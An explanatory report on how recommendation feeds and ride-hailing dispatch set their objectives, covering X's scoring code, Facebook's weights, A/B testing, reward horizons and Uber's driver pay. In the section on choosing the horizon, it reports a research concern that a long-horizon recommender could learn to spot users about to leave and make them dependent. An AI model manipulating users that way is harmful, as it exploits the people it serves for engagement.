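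An outsider still can't recalculate a real user's feed. The trained model and the data behind it matter more than the code, and Narayanan noted in 2023 that platforms generally can't release trained models without endangering users' privacy. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X let outside researchers train and run the Phoenix scoring system before the August release. Their success is evidence that the published code works, but somebody has to inspect the live system to establish that the feed uses the same code and weights. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to do that, according to TechNews 科技新報's *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

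### After the sum

After computing the weighted sum, the program makes further adjustments that can change which of two posts with close scores ranks first. If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, the program compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. Such posts rank below all others but keep their order among themselves.

Another rule gives new posts a chance by letting the program lift one to roughly 15th or 16th place if it has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Without such a rule, a post by an unknown author might never get the reactions that would let the model learn that people like it.

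The next adjustment limits how much of a feed one author can fill. Mintlify, which hosts documentation of the code, gives the multiplier for an author's post as

m(k) = (1 − f) × dᵏ + f,

where k is the number of that author's posts already ranked above it, d is the rate of decay and f is the floor. In the August configuration d is 0.5 and f is 0.25. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If B is its author's second post in the batch, its score falls from 0.098 to 0.061 and A moves ahead.

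X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account that posted it. That alone would lower B's score to 0.0735, just under A's 0.0766. The same discount applies to replies and reposts by accounts the user follows, but not to their original posts. A last step compares posts with one another and balances score against variety. A single setting controls that balance, and it is set to 0.65, where 1 would mean that only the scores count.

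These multipliers are product decisions about how much of the feed to give newcomers, strangers and prolific authors, not predictions about the user. The weighted sum does not include them, so a reader who knew only the weights would get the order of A and B wrong in several of these cases.

Then the program inserts advertisements. It sorts the ranked posts into those that are safe for an advertiser's brand and those that aren't, and places advertisements among the safe ones. It may move ordinary posts to do this, so an advertiser's preferences can change the order that the predictions produced. Suggested accounts to follow go in sixth place, prompts from X go at the top, and a survey, if there is one, goes in twelfth place. Aras also found a path that pins a post to the very top, regardless of its score, when the user's request specifies that post.

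### Facebook's reactions and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's weights became public through leaks. When the company added emoji reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry", it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Suppose a user has a 6% chance of liking one post, and a 1% chance of liking a second post and a 1.5% chance of reacting to it with "angry". If a like counts as 1 and an angry reaction as 5, the first post scores 0.06 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.075 = 0.085. The second post ranks higher, although she is more than twice as likely to react to the first.

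The equal weights are much easier to defend as a measure of involvement than as a measure of value to the user. Choosing an emoji takes a little more trouble than pressing Like, but people often press "angry" about something they would rather not have seen. Milli and colleagues cite internal Facebook evidence that weighting "angry" so heavily increased the amount of false, hostile and poor-quality material.

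Facebook changed its weights in 2018 as part of its move to a metric called "Meaningful Social Interactions". The log doesn't directly record whether an interaction is meaningful, and a long exchange between cousins can look the same whether they are reuniting or arguing. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive content spread and so giving publishers a reason to make more of it.

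Political parties made a similar complaint. According to a leaked Facebook document on research in the European Union, they felt strongly that the change "has forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". The document added that this was leading them into more extreme policy positions.

Some of these reports are stronger evidence than others. A party that has turned to attack advertising has an obvious motive to blame the formula, and the document shows what parties felt but doesn't measure how far they would have gone anyway. Peretti had a similar motive, since his business depended on traffic from Facebook. Still, publishers and parties watch closely which of their posts spread, and both described the same pressure. The finding about angry reactions comes from Facebook's staff, who had better data and less reason to exaggerate. But it concerns the fivefold emoji weight,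 which was in place before 2018, so it can't prove what the later change did.

Milli and colleagues note that Facebook informed its choice of weights by surveying users about how different kinds of engagement relate to what they value. Such a survey can show that a comment usually indicates more interest than a like, but not what publishers will write once they know that comments count for more.

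### What makes a good weight

Milli and colleagues treat the choice of weights as a mathematical problem. In their model, one user sees items from two producers, and on reflection she values one item more than the other. The system predicts several behaviours for each item and ranks the items by the weighted sum. The user benefits when the better item comes first. Each producer wants first place, but any effort spent on provoking reactions, such as writing a misleading headline, reduces its payoff.

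Three properties of a behaviour matter. *Value-faithfulness* is the user's probability of showing the behaviour towards the better item minus her probability of showing it towards the worse one. If she would click on the better item 12% of the time and the worse one 11%, clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.01. If she would like them 6% and 2% of the time, likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.04. *Noise* is the error in the system's predictions, which tends to be larger when there are few past cases to learn from. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for a producer to artificially increase the behaviour.

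Leave the producers' tricks aside for a moment. The chance that the better item ranks first depends on the expected gap between the two scores, divided by the spread of the errors. For behaviours with value-faithfulness V and error variance σ², this ratio is

(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …) / √(2(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)).

The factor of 2 is there because both items' predictions contain errors. Adding a little weight to a behaviour widens the gap in proportion to V and increases the variance in proportion to wσ². At the best set of weights, the gain per unit of added variance is the same for every behaviour, because otherwise moving weight between behaviours would improve the ratio. V/(wσ²) is therefore constant across behaviours, so each weight should be proportional to V/σ².

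For example, suppose likes have V = 1 and σ² = 1, and replies have V = 2 and σ² = 4, in arbitrary units. Replies are twice as faithful but much harder to predict. The best weights are 1 for likes and 0.5 for replies. These give a ratio of 2/2 = 1, and with normally distributed errors the better item comes first about 84% of the time. Weights based only on faithfulness would be 1 for likes and 2 for replies, and the better item would come first about 80% of the time. With either signal alone, it would come first 76% of the time.

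The rule can give rare reactions very large weights. Suppose a like has a V of 0.04 and a typical error of 0.02, while reports, counted in reverse because they indicate a bad post, have a V of 0.0004 and a typical error of 0.001. The like is the better signal, since its V is twice its error and the report's V is less than half its error. Yet the rule gives the like a weight of 0.04/0.0004 = 100 and the report a weight of 0.0004/0.000001 = 400. The predictions for reports are such small numbers that they need a large weight to have any real effect on the score. A weight of −234 may therefore be sensible, but its size alone doesn't show whether it is.

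When producers can respond to the weights, each unit of effort they put into a behaviour raises their score by that behaviour's weight. A producer keeps adding effort until the burden of the next unit outweighs the benefit of a better chance at first place. Producers therefore put more effort into behaviours with higher weights and less into those that are harder to manipulate. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers in the model, so they make the same effort and neither gains an advantage. The better item comes first exactly as often as before, so the best weights for the user don't change, but the producers have wasted their effort. They do best when the weights fall on behaviours that are faithful and hard to manipulate.

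Manipulation doesn't hurt users in the model because their interests are defined only by which item comes first. If both producers write misleading headlines, the user gets two misleading headlines in the correct order, which counts as no loss to her. Milli and colleagues also note that the result wouldn't hold if effort could improve the items themselves. Real producers respond quickly. The week after X's August release, Social Media Today was advising brands that the best way to reach more people was to write posts whose links users would copy.

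Milli and colleagues also tested their rule on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They ranked popular links from 2017 in three ways: by their own weights, by weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and by Facebook's weights of 1 for a like and 5 for every other reaction. They assumed that a "love" reaction indicates real value and judged every other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love". Their weights, which favoured "love" and "wow", produced more user value than either alternative. The links these weights ranked highest also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites.

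The comparison of user value is somewhat unfair to Facebook, because the winning weights were built around the definition of value used in the test. The comparison with the faithfulness-only weights is more informative. Those weights were based on the same definition and still did worse, which suggests that allowing for noise helps. The results on misinformation are the strongest, since the ratings came from independent fact-checkers and were not used to set the weights. However, all of these results come from re-ranking old data, so users never saw the new order and publishers could not adapt to it.

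### Feeds that a model generates whole

A *generative recommender* produces the feed directly, without adding up a separate score for each candidate. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, introduced one called OneRec in 2025. In such a system, each video has a short string of codes, and similar videos share some codes. A model generates the codes for the next few videos one at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence. It first learns from past sessions what people tend to watch. Engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to estimate how well users would receive a list of videos, and adjust the generator to produce more of the lists that the reward model rates highly.

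The weights are now part of the reward used to train the generator. Suppose the generator proposes two lists for the same viewer. The reward model predicts 12 minutes of viewing and one like for the first list, and 10 minutes and three likes for the second. If the reward is minutes plus 2 for each like, the lists score 14 and 16, and training makes the second more probable. If each like adds only 0.5, they score 12.5 and 11.5, and training makes the first more probable. Someone at the company still decides how many minutes a like is worth, or chooses another outcome, such as whether viewers return, from which the reward model learns that rate.

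Rewarding a whole list allows the reward to fall when five videos repeat each other, whereas X has to correct for repetition after Phoenix has scored each post alone. But it also makes the trade-off harder to find and change. X's engineers can lower the reply weight by editing one number in a file, and since August anyone can read that number. In a generative system, the value placed on a like shapes millions of parameters during training. Outsiders have to infer that value from the lists they see, and engineers have to retrain the generator to change it.

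## How experiments and company metrics set the objective

Large companies mostly choose a feed's weights, or the reward that replaces them, by experiment. An engineer proposes a change to the formula. The company tries it in an A/B test against a control group that keeps the old formula, and launches it if a few company metrics improve. The next proposal then has to beat the new formula.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, a Google paper about YouTube, write this as one optimisation inside another. Let Φ stand for everything the engineers can set, including the reward and the design of the model. The inner loop trains the model on logged data and yields the parameters θ*(Φ) with the lowest training error. The outer loop looks for

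Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)),

within limits on costs such as training. M stands for the "north star" metrics, the few figures by which the company judges its success. Training the model doesn't involve M, which the company can measure only by putting the model in front of users. If a company tests comment weights of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and gets the most daily users at 8, it will probably launch 8, even if nobody can explain why 8 is best.

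*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from platforms and universities, estimates that a platform with over ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. These typically last from three days to three months. With so many tests, chance alone produces some winners. If a team tries 20 formulas that make no difference, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to win. Even when the winner is a real improvement, its measured effect tends to be too large, because luck helped it win. To correct for this, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes picking the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with another.

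### Retention as the goal and engagement as the means

The workshop participants all agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes, which they usually track quarterly or yearly. For a feed funded by advertising, this largely means retention, often measured by daily active users. On this account, platforms rank by predicted likes and comments because this brings people back, and they would give up some engagement for more retention.

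Comparisons with unranked feeds suggest that ranking by engagement makes people use a platform more. In 2020 Meta gave some users newest-first feeds for three months, and time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In such experiments, ranking by engagement typically raises long-run daily use by between 1% and 9%. But when engagement and retention rise together, the result can't show which of them the company wants.

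YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. According to Sigerson and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company interested only in immediate viewing would have had good reason to drop the change after three weeks.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that staff often face different incentives. On ad-funded platforms, promotions and bonuses may depend directly on growth in engagement. A team that cuts annoying notifications may discard the change because daily minutes of use fall, even though it would have improved retention months later. The commentary is based on conversations with designers and product managers, and does not report how common such pay arrangements are.

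The two accounts are compatible. Executives can want retention and still give teams engagement targets, because engagement is easier to measure within a quarter. Those teams decide which changes to propose and which to abandon early, so the outer loop may favour engagement more than the executives intend. Even if a company optimised perfectly for retention, its service might not be good for people, who may come back out of habit or because their friends are there.

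### How two weeks stand in for a year

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that outcomes such as retention may take 30, 60 or 90 days to measure, but companies have to make launch decisions sooner. They therefore use a *surrogate*, a short-term measurement that stands in for the long-term outcome.

An analyst can use data from past users whose whole year is on record to predict yearly activity from early activity. Suppose that, among these users, each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with 15 extra active days over the year. If a new formula raises activity in its first two weeks by 0.02 days per user, the predicted gain over the year is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 days per user.

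*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind predicting long-run outcomes from short-run ones. *Surrogacy* requires that, once the analyst knows the short-run outcome (the surrogate), knowing which formula a user had doesn't help predict the long-run outcome. *Comparability* requires that short-run and long-run outcomes are related in the same way in the new test as in the old data. A permanent change to a feed makes surrogacy less plausible because the change keeps affecting users after the test ends.

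The figure of 15 may also overstate the causal effect, because people with plenty of free time use a service a lot both this week and next winter. If an extra active day now causes only 5 more over the year, the true gain is 0.1 days. Staff can also make a predictor less reliable by targeting it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that knows activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well.

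*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an unusually large check published by Netflix, used 14 days of data to predict each user's daily average over 63 days. The statistical conclusions from the predictions matched those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also passed at 63 days, and the prediction identified 65% of all the changes that passed then. No change with a favourable prediction proved significantly harmful at 63 days.

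The 95% overstates how well the short tests predict, because about 79% of the full-length results were not significant, and always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched that share without any data. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two measures partly overlap. The lower figures for launches are more useful, and they still support short tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 53% more tests to make up for the good changes it missed, while a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many. But the study covers one subscription service for two months, so it does not measure effects over the rest of the year.

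Most of the workshop participants thought it rare for a short-run gain to become a long-run loss, or the reverse. They named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including terms that demoted clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Reversals may also be more common than recorded, because teams tend to stop obviously bad tests early, so nobody learns how those changes would have turned out.

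The size of an effect can change greatly over time even if its direction doesn't. Pinterest's notification badges initially raised daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Participants said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only about 28% of it will have appeared by the end of a two-week test. A company that ignores this delay could reject a change that would have been worth making.

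Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking surrogates. They list at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter.

### What a test on individuals misses

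Even a long test can mislead if the two groups affect each other. A company wants to know the *global treatment effect*, the difference between giving everyone the new formula and giving everyone the old one. An ordinary test instead compares two groups that use the same service at the same time.

The treatment and control groups may become too similar. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a new algorithm that leads users to consume more recent material. The old algorithm trains on the same data, so it starts recommending more recent material to the control group, and the comparison understates what the change does. Likes can also carry effects from one group to the other. If the new formula makes the schoolfriend more likely to like the hospital post, the post's author benefits even if she is in the control group.

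In other cases the test overstates the benefit. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. Creators pay for promotion, and an algorithm chooses which of their videos fills each slot. In the standard test, half the creators get the new algorithm and compete with the other half for the same viewers. Videos from the creators with the new algorithm took 56% of the showings.

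That imbalance alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose there are 100 slots and each produces the same number of likes. If the treated creators get 56 slots and the others get 44, the treated creators get 27% more likes. If everyone moves to the new algorithm, the total number of likes doesn't change because there are still only 100 slots.

To find the true effect, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate markets. One ran the standard test, one used only the new algorithm and one used only the old. On one outcome, the standard test showed a significant gain from the new algorithm, while comparing the other two markets showed a significant loss. A company relying on the standard test would have launched the worse algorithm. But separate markets shrink every other experiment's sample and leave viewers with fewer videos to choose from, and a small market may not behave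 like the whole platform.

Publishers' reactions are harder still to measure. If a test applies a new comment weight to 1% of users, a publisher who writes angrier headlines gains extra reach only among that 1% and will hardly notice. After launch, the same headlines gain reach across the whole audience. The test therefore measures the new formula on posts written for the old one. Testing by country would capture more of this response, but there are few countries to compare. A two-week test may also leave out people who didn't open the app in that time, including those who left because of an earlier change.

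### Choosing the horizon

Reinforcement learning can bring some of the later consequences into the training of the model itself. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity to maximise as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H,

where r is the reward at each step, H is the horizon and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. They treat supervised learning as the special case in which the horizon is a single step and the reward is accuracy.

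If the horizon is one session, a recommended video gets credit for what the viewer watches after it in that session. A one-month horizon also gives the video credit for bringing the viewer back, which moves something close to retention from the outer loop into the inner one. The discount factor matters as much as the horizon. With a daily γ of 0.9, a reward 30 days away counts for only 4% of its value, so it has little effect on what the system recommends, whereas with a γ of 0.99 it counts for 74%.

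A month-long sum is harder to learn from, because hundreds of videos may have contributed to one return visit. Gilbert and colleagues also raised a more serious objection in 2022, that a system with a longer horizon might learn to recognise when someone is about to leave and show whatever keeps them there. The sum goes up whether the person stays because the videos are worth watching or because the system has made them dependent on it. Gilbert and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they accept that a very short horizon makes it difficult to tell what users value from what merely engages them.

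### Reinforcement learning by staff, and by software agents

A company can get some of these effects without a reinforcement learning algorithm. When staff repeatedly adjust a system, Gilbert and colleagues call the process "human-driven RL". The formula being tested is the action, and the change in the company's metrics is the reward. Engineers then retrain the model on data from users who have already responded to the last version. After a hundred launches, the feed may have become very good at bringing people back in ways that no engineer planned and no single test revealed.

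The comparison is imperfect because staff can reject a formula that wins an experiment if they dislike how it won. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that such oversight can reduce the risk of a system exploiting its reward. The workshop participants said that launch decisions also consider costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. The comparison is weaker the more often these considerations override the metrics.

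YouTube now has both kinds of loop. The ranking model for its watch page uses reinforcement learning, with a reward built from behaviour within a session. Wang and colleagues have automated much of the outer loop with agents based on Gemini, Google's language model. One agent searches the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and writes new reward formulas. It chooses between them by checking how well each model's predictions match behaviour such as long viewing. It can't use training error, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task and so a lower error. A second agent selects candidates for live A/B tests and collects the results.

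One new reward added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08%, and a metric for the page by 0.17%. In another case, the agents adjusted four numbers in the reward and raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. The agents found these settings in two weeks, after staff had tried for several months without finding any that improved both metrics.

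Google's engineers don't name these metrics. They describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction in some places and as business metrics in others, so the gains are evidence that the agents can raise the company's chosen metrics, but not that viewers are more satisfied. At YouTube, the agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the old workflow. People supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several other systems in which language models do the work of recommendation engineers.

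## How labour platforms match jobs to workers and set pay

A ride-hailing company sends only one driver to each passenger, whereas a feed can show the same post to a million people. The company's program therefore has to choose a whole set of driver-passenger pairs at once. If it gave each driver the job that scored highest for her, it might send several drivers to the same passenger.

### Dispatch as a matching problem

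Every few seconds, the program collects the waiting passengers and the free drivers into a batch. It discards pairs that are too far apart or that break some other rule, and on some platforms a worker's rating decides whether she gets into the batch or onto the shift at all. It then gives each remaining pair a score and looks for the assignment with the highest total. If wᵢⱼ is the score for passenger i and driver j, and aᵢⱼ is 1 when the program pairs them and 0 when it doesn't, the program maximises

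Σ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ

over all pairs, on condition that nobody appears in more than one pair. Mathematicians call this maximum-weight matching. The Hungarian method, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the best assignment without trying every combination.

Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, matches drivers to passengers in batches. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why batches help. Driver B is two minutes from a passenger and driver A is three, so a program that always sends the nearest driver sends B. A minute later, a second passenger asks for a ride, five minutes from B and ten from A. B is already taken, so the program sends A, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. A program that waited for both requests would send A to the first passenger and B to the second, for a total of 8 minutes, but the first passenger would wait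 longer to learn which driver is coming.

The way a dispatch system scores possible matches determines what it optimises. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, at first offered each order to every driver within a set radius and gave it to whoever accepted first. It then began matching orders in batches, using the negative of the pickup distance as the basic score for each match. The total distance is smallest if nobody gets a ride, so the program must also make as many matches as it can. When passengers outnumber drivers, scoring by fare instead sends drivers a long way to the most expensive trips, while people who want short trips miss out in batch after batch, even though fare might seem a more natural score for a company that wants its drivers to earn more.

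### Two drivers and two jobs

Suppose driver 1 has earned £90 today and driver 2 has earned £30. Job X pays £20 and job Y pays £8. Driver 1 is 3 minutes from X and 4 from Y, and driver 2 is 7 minutes from X and 5 from Y. The platform can assign one job to each driver in two ways.

| | 1 takes X, 2 takes Y | 1 takes Y, 2 takes X |
|---|---|---|
| Total pickup time | 3 + 5 = 8 minutes | 4 + 7 = 11 minutes |
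| Driver 1's earnings for the day | £110 | £98 |
| Driver 2's earnings for the day | £38 | £50 |
| Wait for the passenger in job X | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Wait for the passenger in job Y | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |

A program designed to minimise pickup time chooses the first assignment, and one designed to make earnings more equal chooses the second. The drivers earn a total of £28 either way. The more equal assignment mainly disadvantages the passenger in job X, who waits four minutes longer.

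Managers could combine the two aims by subtracting k minutes from a pair's pickup time for every pound it would pay driver 2, the lower earner, and choosing the assignment with the lower total. The first assignment scores 8 − 8k and the second 11 − 20k. Managers would therefore choose the second if k is above 0.25, meaning they value a pound for driver 2 at more than 15 seconds of pickup time.

Neither objective counts unpaid waiting time. Suppose driver 1 has been logged in for ten hours, spent five of them waiting for jobs, and made £90, or £9 an hour. Driver 2 started two hours ago, has been busy throughout, and has made £30, or £15 an hour. The assignment that looks fairer on the day's earnings gives the better job to driver 2, who already has the higher hourly pay.

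### The value of where a driver ends up

A program that minimises pickup time also ignores what happens after the trip, when one driver may be in a busy centre and another in a suburb where nobody wants a taxi. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms*, introduced a score for DiDi that takes this into account. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the score for a pair is

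p + γ^τ V(s′) − V(s).

Here p is the fare, s is the driver's current place and time, and s′ is the place and time at which the trip would end. The pickup and trip together take time τ, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. V is the *value function*, an estimate of the fares an average driver at a given place and time will collect by the end of the day, with later fares counting for less. The engineers also discount the fare p, but the example below omits that discount.

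Suppose a driver is at a station where V is £30, and γ is 0.99 for every ten minutes. One job pays £20 and takes 40 minutes to reach a suburb where V is £12. Its score is 20 + 0.96 × 12 − 30, or about £1.50. Another pays £14 and takes 20 minutes to reach the centre, where V is £28. Its score is 14 + 0.98 × 28 − 30, or about £11.40, so the cheaper trip scores much higher. A long pickup would lower either score because it delays the fare and all later earnings.

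DiDi estimated V from records of its drivers' movements over a period such as a month. Engineers divided each city into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes, and set every value to zero. The program then went through the records one trip at a time and corrected the value of each starting point by

V(s) ← V(s) + α[p + γ^τ V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small step. The square bracket has the same form as the score. If V at the station is £30 and a recorded trip from there brought a £14 fare and led to a place worth £26 after discounting, the bracket is 14 + 26 − 30 = £10. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to £31. Time spent idle counts as a trip with no fare.

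Subtracting V(s) matters when there are more drivers than jobs. If every driver in the batch gets a job, it makes no difference, because the same total comes off every possible assignment. Suppose two drivers are equally close to a job whose fare and destination are together worth £40. One is in a busy street where V is £30, and the other is in a quiet district where V is £18. Their scores are £10 and £22, so the driver in the quiet district gets the job. Qin and colleagues say this promotes fairness. It compensates drivers for being in a bad location but not for having had little work that day, so a driver who has waited in the busy street all afternoon without a fare still loses the job.

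DiDi's score counts fares, but Qin and colleagues describe the aim as maximising drivers' total income. Maximising fares also maximises drivers' income as long as each driver receives a fixed percentage of the fare. If a company varies the percentage from trip to trip, the assignment that brings in the highest total fares may not pay drivers the most.

Lyft's version uses drivers' earnings and allows for the chance that a ride is cancelled. It updates V continuously as trips come in, so its estimates rose in Miami over New Year, when demand rose and drivers were scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later DiDi system that solves the matching problem every two seconds and updates its values every ten.

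### What the field tests measured

DiDi and Lyft test dispatch algorithms by switching a whole city back and forth between two of them, which avoids the interference that distorts an ordinary A/B test. DiDi alternated every three hours and reversed the order the next day. After successful tests, DiDi began using the method of Xu and colleagues in more than 20 Chinese cities. A later version, which estimates V with a neural network, beat the production baseline by 0.5% to 2% on total driver income, the share of orders assigned and the share completed.

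Lyft ran its test in 2021. Most measurements took two or three hours to settle after a switch, because drivers needed time to spread out differently, so Azagirre and colleagues wanted time slots of more than four hours. They also discarded the data from just before and after each switch. Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, cancellations by passengers fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

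The first three results are direct measurements, while the revenue figure is an estimate. Azagirre and colleagues also claim that drivers had better opportunities to earn, but their published results don't include hourly pay.

DiDi has since changed how it combines its predictions. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual system as three stages. Models predict whether the driver will accept and whether the driver or passenger will then cancel, a hand-written formula turns these predictions into a score, and a solver finds the best assignment. GenMatch replaces all three stages with one model, which pairs a driver with a passenger, rules out every other pair that includes either of them, and repeats. The model learns mainly from completed trips, so the network now learns much of the trade-off between aims, as happens in a generative feed.

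In a 14-day test in three cities outside China, GenMatch raised the completion ratio by 3.86% and driver income by 2.99%, and cut average pickup time by 1.84%. The total value of trips rose by 2.97%, almost as much as driver income, which suggests that drivers' share of fares hardly changed.

The size of these gains is uncertain. In the one city where Liu and colleagues ran both a simulation and a live test, completion rose by 1.17% in the simulation and 5.37% in the live test. The simulator may miss something about real drivers. But the live test switched algorithms every hour, which is less time than Lyft's measurements took to settle. GenMatch may therefore also have left drivers badly placed when the old system took over, which would exaggerate the measured gain.

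Other DiDi systems decide how long to hold a request back in case a better match appears. *EXHOLD* (2026) uses a reward that engineers wrote by hand, and reports gains of 0.49% in trip completion and 0.50% in driver income over the production baseline. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) replaces that reward with a learned one, and DiDi compared the two in five Brazilian cities in June 2026. The test's main outcomes were completed trips and driver income, and it used acceptances and cancellations to measure the experience of drivers and passengers. None of these measures includes how long drivers wait between jobs.

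### Who gains from better dispatch

The case for optimisation is strongest when drivers are scarce. The nearest free driver may be far from the passenger, and a driver making that long trip can't serve anyone else. This makes free drivers even scarcer, a spiral economists call a wild goose chase. Better assignment can reverse it, so that passengers wait less, drivers cover fewer miles without a passenger and more people get a ride. Lyft built its system for the long driver shortage that followed the first months of the pandemic.

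Qin and colleagues argue that drivers gain too. If the number of drivers and their hours are fixed, every minute saved on pickups and waiting is a minute more with a paying passenger. Suppose 100 drivers work eight hours each and spend 400 of those 800 hours on trips, 120 on pickups and 280 waiting. A better program cuts pickups to 100 hours. If the company had been turning passengers away, drivers can use the 20 hours saved to carry them.

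If there are no such passengers, the 20 hours become waiting time. If the company recruits ten more drivers while demand stays the same, waiting rises by another 80 hours. The gain to drivers therefore depends on how many drivers compete for the work, which the matching program doesn't control.

### How a platform sets an individual offer

Many ride-hailing drivers used to earn a set rate per mile and minute, less a fixed commission. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein et al., 2025) describes how Uber replaced this in the UK with "dynamic pricing". Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the place, the time, the probability that the passenger or driver will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

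A simple model shows how acceptance data could feed such an offer. If the passenger pays f, the platform offers the driver b, and the driver accepts with probability P(b), the platform's expected margin is

P(b) × (f − b).

Drivers are more likely to accept a higher offer, but it leaves the platform with less money. Suppose the passenger pays £20, and the platform has learned from past offers that one driver is choosy and another seldom refuses.

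| Offer | Choosy driver accepts | Expected margin | Other driver accepts | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 50% | £4.00 | 80% | £6.40 |
| £14 | 80% | £4.80 | 90% | £5.40 |
| £16 | 90% | £3.60 | 95% | £3.80 |

The platform does best by offering the choosy driver £14 and the other driver £12 for the same trip. If the other driver accepts, the platform has more evidence that £12 is enough.

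This is an illustration. Binns and colleagues don't show that Uber sets pay this way, but they quote its chief executive telling investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. That could mean paying people differently for the same trip, or sending airport runs only to drivers who like them. Variable pay can also help drivers. It could offer more for the trip to the quiet suburb to make up for the poor prospects there, which a flat rate would not do.

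Acceptance data affects who receives an offer. *Optimizing Drivers' Discount Order Acceptance Strategies* (2025) cites work from 2017 that predicted whether drivers would accept orders and used those predictions to assign them. GenMatch does the same, and in its live test DiDi sent out 0.17% fewer offers while drivers accepted 2.16% more. The offers may have suited drivers better, or more of them may have gone to drivers who rarely refuse.

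Drivers have noticed this possibility. One told Binns and colleagues that when no jobs arrive, he wonders whether it is because he has just rejected two, and feels he had better accept the next one even if it doesn't suit him. The study found that drivers whose hourly pay did not fall under dynamic pricing had somewhat higher acceptance rates than those whose pay did. This doesn't fit the simple model above, but the difference was small, and drivers who get better offers have more reason to accept them.

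### Uber's pay in the UK before and after dynamic pricing

To study the change, Binns and colleagues used drivers' legal right to a copy of their personal data. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, collected Uber's records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure. The records didn't link payments to trips, so the researchers matched the two by their times.

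Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available, a view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The table gives average pay in the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel and insurance.

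| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickups and trips (Uber) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Pickups, trips and waiting (tribunal) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the approximate share of logged-in time that drivers spent on pickups and trips, which fell from 60% to 53%. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out.

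Averages for all drivers also change as people join and leave. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less afterwards and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if these two averages, unlike the figures in the table, are not adjusted for inflation.

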